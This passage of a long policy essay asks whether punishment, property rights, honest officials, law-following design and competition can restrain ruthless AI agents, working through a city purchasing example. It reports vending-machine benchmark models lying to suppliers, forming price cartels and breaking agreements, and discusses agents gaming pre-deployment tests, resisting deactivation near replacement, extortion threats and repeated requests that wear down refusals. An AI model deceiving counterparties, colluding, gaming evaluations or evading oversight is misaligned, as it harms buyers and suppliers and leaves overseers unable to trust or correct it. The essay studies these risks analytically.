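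LoPucki's point about hidden control still holds. In 2021 Congress required most companies to report who owns or controls them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted those formed in the United States. Banks are a bigger obstacle, because they have to identify a human who controls any company that opens an account. A memberless company would therefore need a human to pose as its controller, or have to do business in cryptocurrency.

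The new state laws do not clearly close this route. In Bayern's scheme, the company is the legal person and the software only controls it. Idaho's law expressly preserves the status of companies that the state recognised before July 2022 (*Idaho Legislation*). Ohio's bill would stop a company from naming an AI as its manager, but software may not need a formal position if the operating agreement makes its decisions binding. Requiring every company to have a human who can overrule its software and is responsible for what it does would address the problem more directly.

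A ruthless agent may not need such an elaborate scheme. It would have nearly the same power if a company's human owner did whatever it suggested, and no company law forbids owners from following bad advice.

### When the threat of punishment works

The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that anyone who wants to know what the law is should look at it as a "bad man" would, someone who cares only about the consequences of breaking it. Such an agent obeys when

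probability of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the law.

Suppose an agent gains 100 by breaking a law and the penalty is 300. The law deters the agent only if the chance of being caught and punished is above one in three. At 40% the expected penalty is 120, so the agent obeys, and at 25% it is 75, so the agent breaks the law. If the authorities also take back the 100 whenever they punish the agent, the threshold falls to one in four. Detection alone isn't enough, because an agent that is caught but not punished loses nothing.

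For an AI, the penalty is the harder number to estimate. A fine can take only what the offender owns. If an agent has assets of 50, it loses only 50 even if it is certain to be caught, which is less than the 100 it gains. An agent without legal personhood owns nothing, so the fine falls on its developer or user, who may have put the agent in a company with few assets.

Deactivating the agent is a limited alternative because an AI can exist in many copies. If 1,000 copies share a goal, deleting one leaves 999 to pursue it. Withdrawing the whole model would be a far heavier penalty than any human offender faces, since one copy's offence would end the work of all 1,000. However, a city that relies on the model for its purchasing might not dare to withdraw it, and the agent may predict this.

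Deactivation also deters an agent only if the agent has a goal it would otherwise keep pursuing. Suppose each further month of operation is worth 50 to an agent, and the city plans to replace it after six months. At the start, the agent would lose 300 if deactivated, so a detection rate above one in three is enough to deter an offence worth 100 to it. In the last month it would lose only 50, so even certain detection would not deter the same offence. The city should therefore check an agent most carefully shortly before replacing it, or not tell it the replacement date.

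Kolt raises other doubts about punishing AI agents. Developers may not want to build in sanctions that could cost them business, and people may not be able to disable agents much more capable than they are. An AI's motives may also differ so much from those of people and companies that the usual penalties do not affect it.

An AI could be easier to catch than a person, because the city can record every message it sends and every payment it makes. If auditors check a random 5% of contracts and the penalty is 300, the expected penalty is 15, which deters any theft worth less than 15 but not one worth 100. A sensible city would sample the small contracts and have people examine every large one.

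Logs help only if the agent cannot alter them and someone understands them. Kolt quotes a scenario by the security researcher Bruce Schneier in which people give an AI the world's financial data and laws and tell it to make as much profit as it legally can. Schneier expects it to find loopholes, some so complex that nobody would ever notice them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that large numbers of agents could learn to get around rules that lawmakers wrote to stop humans from manipulating markets. Many offences also require intent, which is hard to establish for an AI.

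Pushing detection towards 100% would have drawbacks for people too. Kolt warns that AI could make "perfect enforcement" possible, with a penalty for every minor offence. People could then no longer resist an unjust law by disobeying it, and whoever controlled the enforcing agents would have enormous power.

The threat of punishment doesn't restrain an agent that can change the law instead of breaking it. Kolt gives the example of an AI that writes lenient cryptocurrency rules and then benefits from them. AI already drafts some laws. In 2023, the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a water meter ordinance written by ChatGPT, and the United Arab Emirates plans to use AI for national legislation. Human legislators also write rules that apply to themselves, but other people with different interests usually have to agree. If one company's model drafts the rules and also helps judges interpret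 them, a bias in the model could affect both the drafting and the interpretation. Anyone checking a proposed handover should find out whether the agent would have any say over its own rules, its auditors' budget or the choice of auditors.

### Property and contract as reasons to cooperate

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, argues that even selfish AI agents would mostly obey the law if it gave them something to gain. He proposes letting them own property and make contracts, an idea Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein had already developed in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. At present, an AI that reveals goals of its own risks being modified or shut down, so it has a reason to hide them. With legal rights, it could pursue them openly.

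Barnett's example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it is about as capable as a human, it would do better to earn money and buy paperclips than to steal them, because it could be deactivated for stealing and would then get no more. Barnett does not propose dropping other controls on AI and accepts that the argument fails for an AI that values stealing for its own sake.

Owning property would give an agent more to lose, but it would also let the agent pay for lawyers, lobbyists and human helpers, who could make punishment less likely. If having 300 in the bank raised the agent's penalty from 50 to 300 but cut the chance of punishment from 60% to 10%, the expected penalty would still be 30.

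Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that Barnett's plan was like ending burglary by handing burglars the money. Whatever the law permits, an AI that would gain by breaking it will look for ways to do so. An AI that wants paperclips can get more of them if it can own property, and might get more still if it can also secretly release a disease.

Barnett appealed to *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders ever fight, when war destroys things the two sides could have shared. Suppose people and an AI dispute resources worth 100. The AI would win a fight 30% of the time, and each side would lose 20 by fighting, whoever won. The AI can then expect 30 − 20 = 10 from a fight, and people can expect 70 − 20 = 50. Both sides therefore do better with any agreement that gives the AI between 10 and 50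 and people the rest. Fearon concluded that rational sides fight mainly when each has a reason to mislead the other about its strength or resolve, or when they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement.

That last condition is a serious problem for Barnett, because AI is becoming more capable. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 80%, it could expect 60 from fighting and the people nothing. An AI that had settled for 30 would then want a new agreement. Fearon's theory supports Barnett's plan while the balance of power is stable, but predicts trouble when one side is gaining quickly.

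Byrnes raised a different objection to the use of Fearon. In his example, an AI could double its expected wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40% chance of being caught. Both sides would prefer a peaceful agreement in which people pay the AI not to do it, but this is extortion, and another AI could make the same demand five minutes later. An AI might also profit from a secret attack when it could not safely make an open threat.

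Barnett answered that attacking humans in the near future would not benefit AI agents, because the survivors would retaliate. Later, Barnett argued, humans would control so little that agents would have few reasons to harm them, and agents might protect weaker parties because they could themselves fall behind newer models. Even with some extortion, Barnett expects people to be better off than if AI had never existed, perhaps with a comfortable retirement. That might be a good life, but people who depend on the goodwill of AI agents are no longer restraining them, so this part of the reply weakens the claim that institutions would restrain such agents more than it supports it.

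Another commenter supported Barnett with examples from history. Religious toleration let Europeans with incompatible beliefs live together. Drug cartels use violence partly because they can't ask the state to protect their property, and a rogue AI that expects to be shut down if anyone finds it is in a similar position. Byrnes accepted that ruthless agents can cooperate if they watch each other carefully or if a well-informed, powerful enforcer oversees them. Both sides agree that incentives matter, but they disagree about whether the enforcers would be reliable.

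### Why enforcement needs honest people

Byrnes thinks that law works because nearly everybody wants to fit in with their society's norms. Most people never seriously consider theft or fraud, so they don't calculate whether they would benefit from it. Byrnes roughly estimates that only about 1% of people lack this motivation, which makes it fairly easy to find honest police, judges and tax inspectors. If 99% lacked it, nearly every enforcer might break the law too.

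Barnett replied that people are mostly honest because dishonesty usually fails. Societies learned by trial and error to punish cheating, and rational AI agents facing similar problems should learn similar habits. When cheating works, as when students have ChatGPT do their homework, it spreads until schools change the rules.

Both accounts could be partly right. People may adopt a norm because it benefits them and then follow it out of conscience even when it doesn't, which is why a tax inspector may refuse a bribe that nobody would discover. A ruthless agent would take the bribe, because it reconsiders each time whether following the norm is in its interest.

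The number of honest officials directly affects deterrence. For example, investigators might find 40% of offences, but each case might then have to pass through five officials, any of whom could suppress it.

| Chance that each official is honest | Chance that a case survives all five | Overall chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 38% |
| 90% | 59% | 24% |
| 50% | 3% | 1% |

With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 300, the law deters the agent only in the first row. Institutions can rely less on honesty by letting several people raise the alarm separately. If three auditors each see the whole case and any one of them can report it, the chance that at least one is honest is 87.5%, even when each is as likely to be corrupt as honest. That protection disappears if the auditors are copies of one AI model, because they would probably all be honest or all be corrupt.

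Ordinary staff can also protect democracy by refusing orders, which is why Alexander worries about obedient AI soldiers. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about police and civil servants. Wolfgang Kapp's rebels seized Berlin in March 1920 but gave up within a week, after civil servants withheld cooperation and workers held a general strike. Loyal AI agents in those jobs would not refuse orders, whether from a human leader or a ruthless agent in office.

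O'Keefe and colleagues also show how the problem could arise in cases much less serious than a coup. In their scenario, a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save their eyesight is disrespectful to a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note stopping the medicine to make an example of the prisoner. Under American law the prisoner can sue the warden, and human staff who break the law also risk lawsuits or prosecution. An AI agent in the same job would not personally fear either. The threat of legal action is already a weak deterrent for human staff, because governments often pay damages on their behalf and federal officers have broad immunity from lawsuits, but it is still better than no deterrent.

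*How AI Destroys Institutions*, by the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, argues that AI can weaken enforcement without being ruthless. It says that ordinary use of AI erodes the expertise, cuts short the deliberation and weakens the ties between colleagues that courts, universities and newspapers depend on. This is plausible, since even honest purchasing officers will struggle to spot a dishonest recommendation if they have not compared bids themselves for five years. But the reasoning does not support the word "destroys", because an institution can choose which tasks to keep for people. A purchasing office that compared the bids for one contract in ten without AI would keep some of its skill and also have a check on the agent.

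A more sweeping argument holds that no existing institution can restrain ruthless people who use AI, and that this will be even truer once AI systems seek power themselves. Its supporters say that companies understand the technology much better than governments do, that lobbyists influence the rules or become the officials who write them, and that regulators face too many complex problems at once. These weaknesses are real and are good reasons to lower the estimated chance of detection, but not to zero, because they don't prove that restraint is impossible. Aircraft makers also know more than their regulators, yet flying has become very safe. Regulators can use AI too, and a rule can work without inspectors who understand the whole technology, for instance by making a company pay for any harm its product does.

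### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

If AI agents do the work of officials, developers could try to build them to refuse unlawful orders, as a good official would. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law require this, especially in government. They contrast a "law-following AI", which is loyal to its principal only within the law, with an "AI henchman", whose main reason for obeying the law is to keep its principal out of trouble.

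The proposal does not require legal personhood. O'Keefe and colleagues call an entity a "legal actor" if the law attributes actions to it and imposes duties on it, whether or not it has rights. Young children have rights but few duties, so in principle an AI could have duties and no rights. O'Keefe and colleagues compare such an AI to a knife that could sense it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade. It would seem reasonable to give the knife a duty to do so without also giving it rights such as the vote.

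They address the problem of intent by arguing that an intention is largely a plan or disposition to bring something about, which courts could look for in an AI without deciding whether it has feelings. A Utah court might still have to decide whether imposing duties on an AI amounts to recognising it as a person, because the Utah Legislature (2024) defined legal personhood as a person's "legal rights and obligations".

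Kolt links this proposal to the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who said people take an "internal point of view" when they treat the law as a standard for their own conduct and not merely as a threat. An agent with this attitude would obey even when nobody was watching, so the detection rate would matter much less. It might also respect a law's purpose and not just its wording, unlike Schneier's loophole-hunting AI.

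Kolt doubts that developers can reliably build a law-following agent, since getting AI to follow its users' instructions is hard enough. AI agents also tend to find shortcuts that score well on a measure without achieving its purpose. O'Keefe and colleagues propose testing agents before governments deploy them and requiring a minimum score, but a ruthless agent that recognised the test could pass. Law-following design is therefore better at preventing a ruthless human from misusing an obedient agent than at restraining an agent that is itself ruthless and good at hiding it.

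Even a sincere agent would have to refuse unlawful orders very consistently. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding in early 2025 that GPT-4.5 refused between 85% and 99% of requests that broke its rules. Those were company rules, not laws, and newer models may do better, but an official could keep asking any agent that refuses imperfectly. If an agent refused 99% of unlawful orders and each attempt was independent, an official who asked 50 times would succeed at least once about 40% of the time. A human subordinate would remember the earlier attempts and might report them. Governments could add a similar safeguard to agents by sending every refusal to an inspector whom the official does not control.

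How well law-following agents behave also depends on how good the laws are. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer legal duties to values that AI companies choose, because elected legislatures make the law and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. This argument is strong in a working democracy but much weaker where a ruler has already rewritten the constitution, because an agent built to obey the law would then enforce the ruler's laws.

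### Duties on the people behind the agent

The law can also impose duties on the people who make and use an agent. O'Keefe and colleagues list those who develop, possess, deploy or use one. For example, a developer might have to take reasonable care that an agent follows the law, while a company that deploys a lawless agent might have to pay for any harm it causes, whether or not the company was careless.

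These duties avoid several difficulties with punishing AI, because companies have assets and executives fear prison. But O'Keefe and colleagues do not think liability after the event is enough where the stakes are high. Investigators may not be able to detect what a deceptive agent did or prove that it caused the harm. A company can go bankrupt before it pays, and governments often have immunity. O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about requiring tests before an agent gets government power. They are more hesitant about requiring approval for private agents, because that could restrict innovation and personal freedom.

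The city could apply the deterrence calculation to its vendor. Suppose the agent could secretly steer a contract to earn the vendor an extra $2 million, and auditors would discover this 20% of the time. The vendor would be better off honest only if the penalty for being caught exceeded $10 million, or $8 million if the city also recovered the $2 million. If the vendor had only $1 million, the city could require a $10 million guarantee from an insurer, which could recover any payout from the vendor's wealthier parent company. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the agent.

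The guarantee gives the vendor a reason to control the agent, but not the ability. If the agent pursues its own goal and does not care what happens to the vendor, a $10 million penalty affects its behaviour only to the extent that the vendor can detect what the agent is doing and switch it off. The city should therefore ask the vendor to show, in a live test, that it can stop the agent halfway through awarding a contract.

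## Checking whether competition favours ruthless agents

Competition makes ruthless agents more common only where ruthlessness works better than honesty, and often it doesn't. It works best among strangers who deal with each other once and can't check what happened. In the experiments so far, training AI models to win over an audience usually made them slightly more deceptive, but the model that earned the most in a simulated business never lied.

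### How selection works

Selection pressure is the tendency of a competitive setting to make some types of agent more common than others. It can produce ruthless agents even if nobody wants them. The agents must differ, for example in whether they cheat suppliers. Something must also copy them, as when a company installs more copies of an agent that did well, and it must copy one type more often than the other.

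Suppose that 1% of the purchasing agents in use are ruthless, and that the ratio of ruthless to honest agents grows by 10% each round. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so the two types are equal in number after n rounds, where 1.1ⁿ = 99. This takes about 48 rounds. After about 48 more, 99% of the agents are ruthless.

The speed depends on the size of the advantage and the length of a round. With an advantage of 2%, ruthless agents need about 232 rounds to reach half. If a round is a yearly contract, even 48 rounds take nearly half a century, which leaves plenty of time to notice the trend. If companies switch agents every week, 48 rounds take less than a year.

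A penalty that outweighs the advantage reverses the result. If buyers catch and drop one ruthless agent in ten each round, the ratio of ruthless agents to others changes by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and ruthless agents slowly disappear. If buyers catch one in eleven, the ratio stays constant. Legal penalties can have the same effect when courts enforce them.

The constant 10% advantage is the least realistic assumption here. How much a ruthless agent gains depends on whom it meets, what they know about it and whether they can go elsewhere.

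### Natural selection or domestication

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI already meets the conditions for natural selection. He expects competing companies and armed forces to adopt whichever agents give them an edge, and the most successful agents to deceive others and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on that paper, counts any trait as selfish if it expands AI's influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI that helps people build a more intelligent but less understandable successor is selfish, even if it is honest throughout. Growth in AI's influence therefore does not show that competition favours ruthless agents.

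The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that AI development looks more like domestication than like evolution in the wild. Farmers who want calm cattle breed from the calm ones, and AI buyers can likewise choose obedient agents, even in a fiercely competitive market. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they copied themselves and competed without human supervision.

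Domestication selects for the traits breeders measure. Breeders who pick the hens that lay the most eggs can end up with aggressive hens, because a hen can lay more by bullying its cagemates. In the 1990s, the geneticist William Muir instead picked whole cages by their combined results, and the yearly death rate fell from 68% to about 9% within a few generations. A city that judges a purchasing agent only by the prices it pays might similarly get an agent that cheats suppliers until the good ones stop bidding.

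### When cooperation beats cheating

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod showed that cooperation can win without anyone to enforce it. He invited experts to submit programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or cheat in each round. Each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater scores 5 and the other scores 0. The program that won both of his tournaments, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

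Axelrod then let the programs multiply in proportion to their scores. One program that was good at exploiting weak opponents spread at first but declined once those opponents had died out.

Cooperation wins only if the chance of another round, w, is high enough. A player who always cheats against tit for tat scores 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. If w is above one half, that is worse than cooperating and scoring 3 every round. Cheating every other round works better than always cheating, and w has to exceed two-thirds for steady cooperation to beat it. A supplier therefore has a reason to be honest if it expects the city to renew its contract, but not if it is about to close down.

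With w at 0.9, two players using tit for tat average 30 points each over a game. A player who always cheats averages 14 points against tit for tat, which gets 9, and two cheats get 10 each. In a market where 99% play tit for tat and 1% cheat, the cheats would average about 14 points and the others almost 30, so the cheats' share would shrink. Tit for tat can also spread in a market made up mostly of cheats, because it outscores cheating once more than about 6% of players use it. Real agents also make mistakes, and a payment that is late by accident can set off a long run of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players, so slightly more forgiving strategies do better in practice.

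Reputation can replace repeated meetings when agents mostly deal with strangers. In a simple model by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, cooperation can survive if

chance of knowing a partner's record > cost of cooperating ÷ benefit to the partner.

When honest delivery costs a supplier 2 and is worth 10 to the buyer, reputation can keep suppliers honest only if buyers know a supplier's record more than 20% of the time. An AI agent can weaken this protection by starting again under a new name. But copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so buyers who know which model they are dealing with can learn from other buyers' experience with it.

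Honest agents can also refuse to deal with ruthless ones, which then lose all future business with them. This works only if the honest agents recognise a ruthless partner before it does them serious harm and have somebody else to deal with. For example, a city can't refuse to deal with a vendor's agent if its purchasing software works only with that agent.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews models of populations that mix adaptive players with simple programs. A small fraction of programs that always cooperate can sustain cooperation, depending on how strongly the other players favour copying whoever is most successful. Where players have reputations, programs that help only well-regarded partners can spread cooperation widely. A government could apply this result by putting reliably honest agents into a market. However, Han and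 colleagues warn that these models usually treat AI agents as independent, while real agents with the same owner might coordinate.

### What happens to ruthless people

We have a longer record of human careers than of any AI experiment. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) combined 92 samples of people to test how psychopathic traits, such as callousness and a lack of remorse, relate to becoming a leader and leading well. People with more of these traits were very slightly more likely to become leaders (a correlation of about 0.07) and, if anything, slightly worse at leading (about −0.04).

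If half the people in a group became leaders, a correlation of 0.07 would mean that about 53 or 54% of the more psychopathic half did so, compared with 46 or 47% of the rest. If this small advantage applied at each of five promotions, about two-thirds of the people at the top would come from the more psychopathic half. The meta-analysis doesn't show that the advantage repeats, and poor performance could cancel it out later in a career.

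The results also differed by gender, with psychopathic traits associated with slightly better leadership ratings for men and worse ones for women. Observers may have admired traits in men that they disliked in women. If so, how much ruthlessness helps a candidate depends partly on the people choosing.

These findings may understate the advantage of a ruthless AI agent. Psychopathic people are often impulsive as well as callous, and impulsiveness gets them caught, but an AI agent could be callous and very patient.

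### Training models to win customers and votes

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train AI models to win an audience's approval. It used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each product, election candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o mini, then each picked the message they preferred.

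One training method taught the model to write more like the winning messages. A second method, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's reasons. The models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou then tested them on new products, candidates and stories, and used GPT-4o to look for false or misleading claims. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Gain in win rate over the untrained model (points) | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
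|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, but from a low level. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the fifth row. Its headline result for sales pairs a 6.3% gain from one training method with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing from another. The method that produced the 6.3% gain increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7%.

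Deception explains little of the success in sales. Llama's win rate rose by 5.9 points, while its deceptive pitches rose by 0.3 in every 100. Even if each of those extra pitches had turned a loss into a win, they would have added only 0.3 points. GPT-4o may have missed milder exaggeration, but most of the gain probably came from better writing. On social media, false claims could account for more of the gain, up to 3.1 of Qwen's 7.5 points.

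Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But neither they nor the simulated customers could find out whether a description was true. In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product information didn't include the material. A real buyer who received a hard plastic case could return it and leave a bad review. The experiment therefore shows that models can become more deceptive when their only feedback is a single choice by an audience that can't check their claims, but not that deception would win in a market with returns and reviews.

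### Competing vending-machine businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives models a longer and more realistic task. Each model gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year, choosing products, setting prices and emailing suppliers to make as much money as it can. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the results as of September and how the models behaved.

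| Model | Average final balance when playing alone | Conduct across all its games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

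The most honest model came first, so a model doesn't have to lie to do well. The table can't show whether lying helps, because the models also differ in how good they are at business. Lying did help in one case that Andon Labs describes, where Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. To measure how much lying helps, researchers would have to run the same model with and without a strict instruction to be truthful.

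Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 in games with no rivals to collude with, so its refusal to join cartels can't explain the difference.

In four games where the three newest models ran machines at the same location, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. All three lie to suppliers, so these games don't show whether honest agents lose to dishonest ones. A match between Astra and Sol would be more informative.

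An earlier competition, in summer 2026, involved more betrayal. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. After abandoning a deal with Kimi K3, Opus 5 said nothing about it for a week while Kimi K3 lost sales to cheaper rivals.

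Vending Times says that Opus 5 finished this competition with the highest balance, $11,182. But Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard lists that figure as Opus 5's average when playing alone, so it isn't evidence that breaking agreements was profitable.

Buyers could choose a dishonest agent for reasons unrelated to its dishonesty. A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs $104 in fees to its developer, compared with $810 for Astra. After fees, Astra is only $381 ahead, well within the margin of error. A company with hundreds of machines and a limited budget for AI might sensibly pick Sol, and its lying to suppliers would spread because the model is cheaper.

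There is little sign so far that competition is selecting among AI-run businesses in the real world. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents invent businesses and try to make a profit from actual customers. Eight of those businesses had made 11 sales between them and lost a total of $1,142. Customers are rejecting nearly all of them, whether or not they are honest.

### People who want the agent to cheat

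A buyer may prefer an agent that cheats other people, as long as it is honest with the buyer. In 2025, Köbis and colleagues published 13 studies in Nature on how delegation affects honesty. In one task, people saw a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves. When they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow, about 75% were honest. When they instead set the machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

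A vague goal seems to let people profit from a lie without asking for one. The effect appeared whether people chose to delegate or had to. Köbis and colleagues also had people instruct language models in ordinary words, and the models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human helpers did. Forbidding the specific kind of cheating reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The models were older than those in the vending competition, so current ones may refuse more often.

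An instruction to maximise profit resembles the goal setting in that experiment. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes an early 2026 game in which Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel and secretly steered rivals to expensive suppliers. Some agents that look ruthless may be obeying a carelessly written goal. A city can test for this cheaply by adding "do not make false statements to bidders" to the instruction "get the lowest price", then checking whether the agent's behaviour changes.

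### Ruthlessness that comes from training

Training resembles selection, because developers have a model try a task many times and adjust it towards the attempts that scored well. But training changes how each model behaves, while market selection changes which models people use. Researchers can tell them apart by tracking the same models over time. If dishonest models gain customers while each model's behaviour stays the same, market selection is the cause. If each new version is less honest than the last, the cause is more likely to be training.

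The vending results mostly suggest that training explains the ruthless conduct. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers even in games without rivals, so competition in the game can't have caused those lies. Conduct also changed sharply, in both directions, from one release to the next. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Opus 4.8 an improvement on earlier Claude models and Fable 5 a step back. Opus 5 then joined cartels in every competitive game, while Opus 5.5 joined none. Andon Labs thinks that models misbehave when their training rewards it and then find ways to excuse it to themselves. This is an interpretation, because outsiders can't see what the training rewarded.

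Steven Byrnes expects training to produce ruthlessness even without competition. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) acting at random would never manage something as hard as building innovative companies for years without human help. Byrnes sees only two methods that could work. The AI can imitate skilled people, or it can search for whatever actions achieve its goal, which Byrnes calls consequentialism.

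Byrnes doesn't expect today's language models to be ruthless by default, because an AI that imitates people picks up their scruples along with their skills. An AI that searches for whatever works has no scruples unless somebody builds them in. If such an AI loses points when people notice it lying, it learns to avoid getting caught.

Byrnes then argues that imitation can't take AI far beyond human knowledge. Suppose someone sealed millions of language models in a box for thousands of years and hoped they would invent new sciences, as humans did. The models would need a way to decide which of their ideas to keep. He thinks only a test based on results could keep them from accumulating errors, and that over the centuries those results would outweigh everything the models had learned from human writing.

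Humans are a counterexample, since they pursue long-term goals and most aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to their evolved social instincts and believes an equivalent for AI probably exists, but says nobody knows how to build it yet.

Some commenters think character training, which teaches a model to act on stated values, is already a partial answer. One gave it a more than 50% chance of keeping a human-level AI decent if developers continued the training while the AI learned. Byrnes replied that character training relies on a pattern in human writing, where people who promise to be honest usually are. A model that had drifted far from human writing might lose that connection. Developers could have a second AI with fixed values judge the first, but a powerful enough model might learn to fool the judge.

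Another reply is based on partner choice. A person who exploited friends whenever it seemed safe would probably end up with fewer of them, because people are good at reading each other and keeping up a pretence is hard work. Developers can examine an AI much more closely than friends examine each other. Byrnes answered that a ruthless agent can copy any strategy that works, including kindness, and drop it when nobody is watching, but acknowledged that this assumes nobody can read the AI's thoughts.

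A commenter also suggested that ruthless AI systems might do a lot of damage without gaining control, because humans and other AI systems would recognise them and refuse to cooperate. Byrnes expects every superintelligence to be ruthless, which would leave no honest ones to join humans in refusing. The two sides differ most on this point. Partner choice can protect people only while there are enough honest agents of similar ability to choose instead.

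Recent models give some evidence against a simple link between going beyond human knowledge and ruthlessness. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company built Astra with reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, and the model has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Astra is also the model that never lied in the vending game, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol did lie. Astra falls well short of the AI Byrnes has in mind, which would keep learning for years without human input. Byrnes says a decent model trained entirely by trial and error, with no human writing, would definitely be confusing on this theory.

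### What buyers and voters can see

Buyers can reward honesty only if they can tell honest agents from dishonest ones. A city sees at once what an agent pays for asphalt, but it won't learn that the agent invented a rival quote unless it reads the emails or a supplier complains. Andon Labs found the lies by comparing the models' messages with their reasoning and with the true prices they had access to. A city could do the same with a sample of its agent's messages if its contract with the vendor guaranteed access to those records.

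Developers have begun to compete on good behaviour. OpenAI advertises Astra as its most aligned model and reports that the model never went beyond an authorised target in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. That is encouraging, because a company wouldn't advertise a trait buyers didn't care about. But OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models, and buyers can't easily repeat it.

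A developer's own tests can also miss what happens in a particular job. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among Anthropic's recent models in the company's own tests. Five days later, Andon Labs published results from the competition in which Opus 5 broke 11 agreements. Both findings could be accurate, since Anthropic used standard test situations and Andon Labs had the model compete in business for a year. A city should give more weight to the test that is more like purchasing, ideally one run by somebody the vendor doesn't pay.

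Buyers can also catch more ruthless agents by sharing what they find. In the example with the 10% advantage, buyers had to catch more than one in eleven ruthless agents each round, or about 9%. Ruthless agents would spread in a city that caught only 3%. If four cities each had an independent 3% chance of catching the same agent, and all of them dropped it when one did, together they would catch about 11%, just enough to stop the spread. The cities would need to investigate before acting, because false alarms remove honest agents too. If they wrongly dropped 5% of honest agents each round, they would have to catch nearly 14% of the ruthless ones.

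Voters see less than buyers do, mainly campaign messages and a few large results that often come years later and have many possible causes. If each round were a four-year term, ruthless officeholders with a 10% advantage would need almost two centuries to grow from 1% of officeholders to half. Campaign messages can evolve much faster, because an AI can try thousands of versions in a day and keep the ones people like. In El and Zou's election task, that kind of feedback led both models to make more false claims. Voters considering an AI agent for office would learn more from an independently checked public record of which earlier promises it kept than from anything it said in the campaign.

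## Finding out whether power given to AI can be taken back

A city can usually take one job back from an AI agent, but it may be unable to take back all of them. Suppose 20 officers award ten kinds of contract. Each year the council votes to let an agent take over one more kind, and the city doesn't replace the two officers who retire. In the third year, the city could take back road repair contracts by borrowing officers who still handle other kinds. After the tenth year, no officers are left. The council has in effect closed the purchasing office through ten votes, each of which a later council could repeal, without ever voting on the closure itself.

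Anyone assessing the latest proposal therefore also has to look at the total. The city has to be able to switch the agent off, and people also have to be able to choose a different goal and get somebody to carry it out. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists the inability to set or re-set goals among the ways people can lose control.

### How competition removes people from decisions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole societies in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Part of their argument is that competition pushes organizations to delegate decisions to AI. A company whose managers approve every decision may have higher costs and act more slowly than a rival that lets AI decide, so it has to delegate too or lose customers. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. An honest, competent agent can displace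 people just as well as a deceptive or ruthless one.

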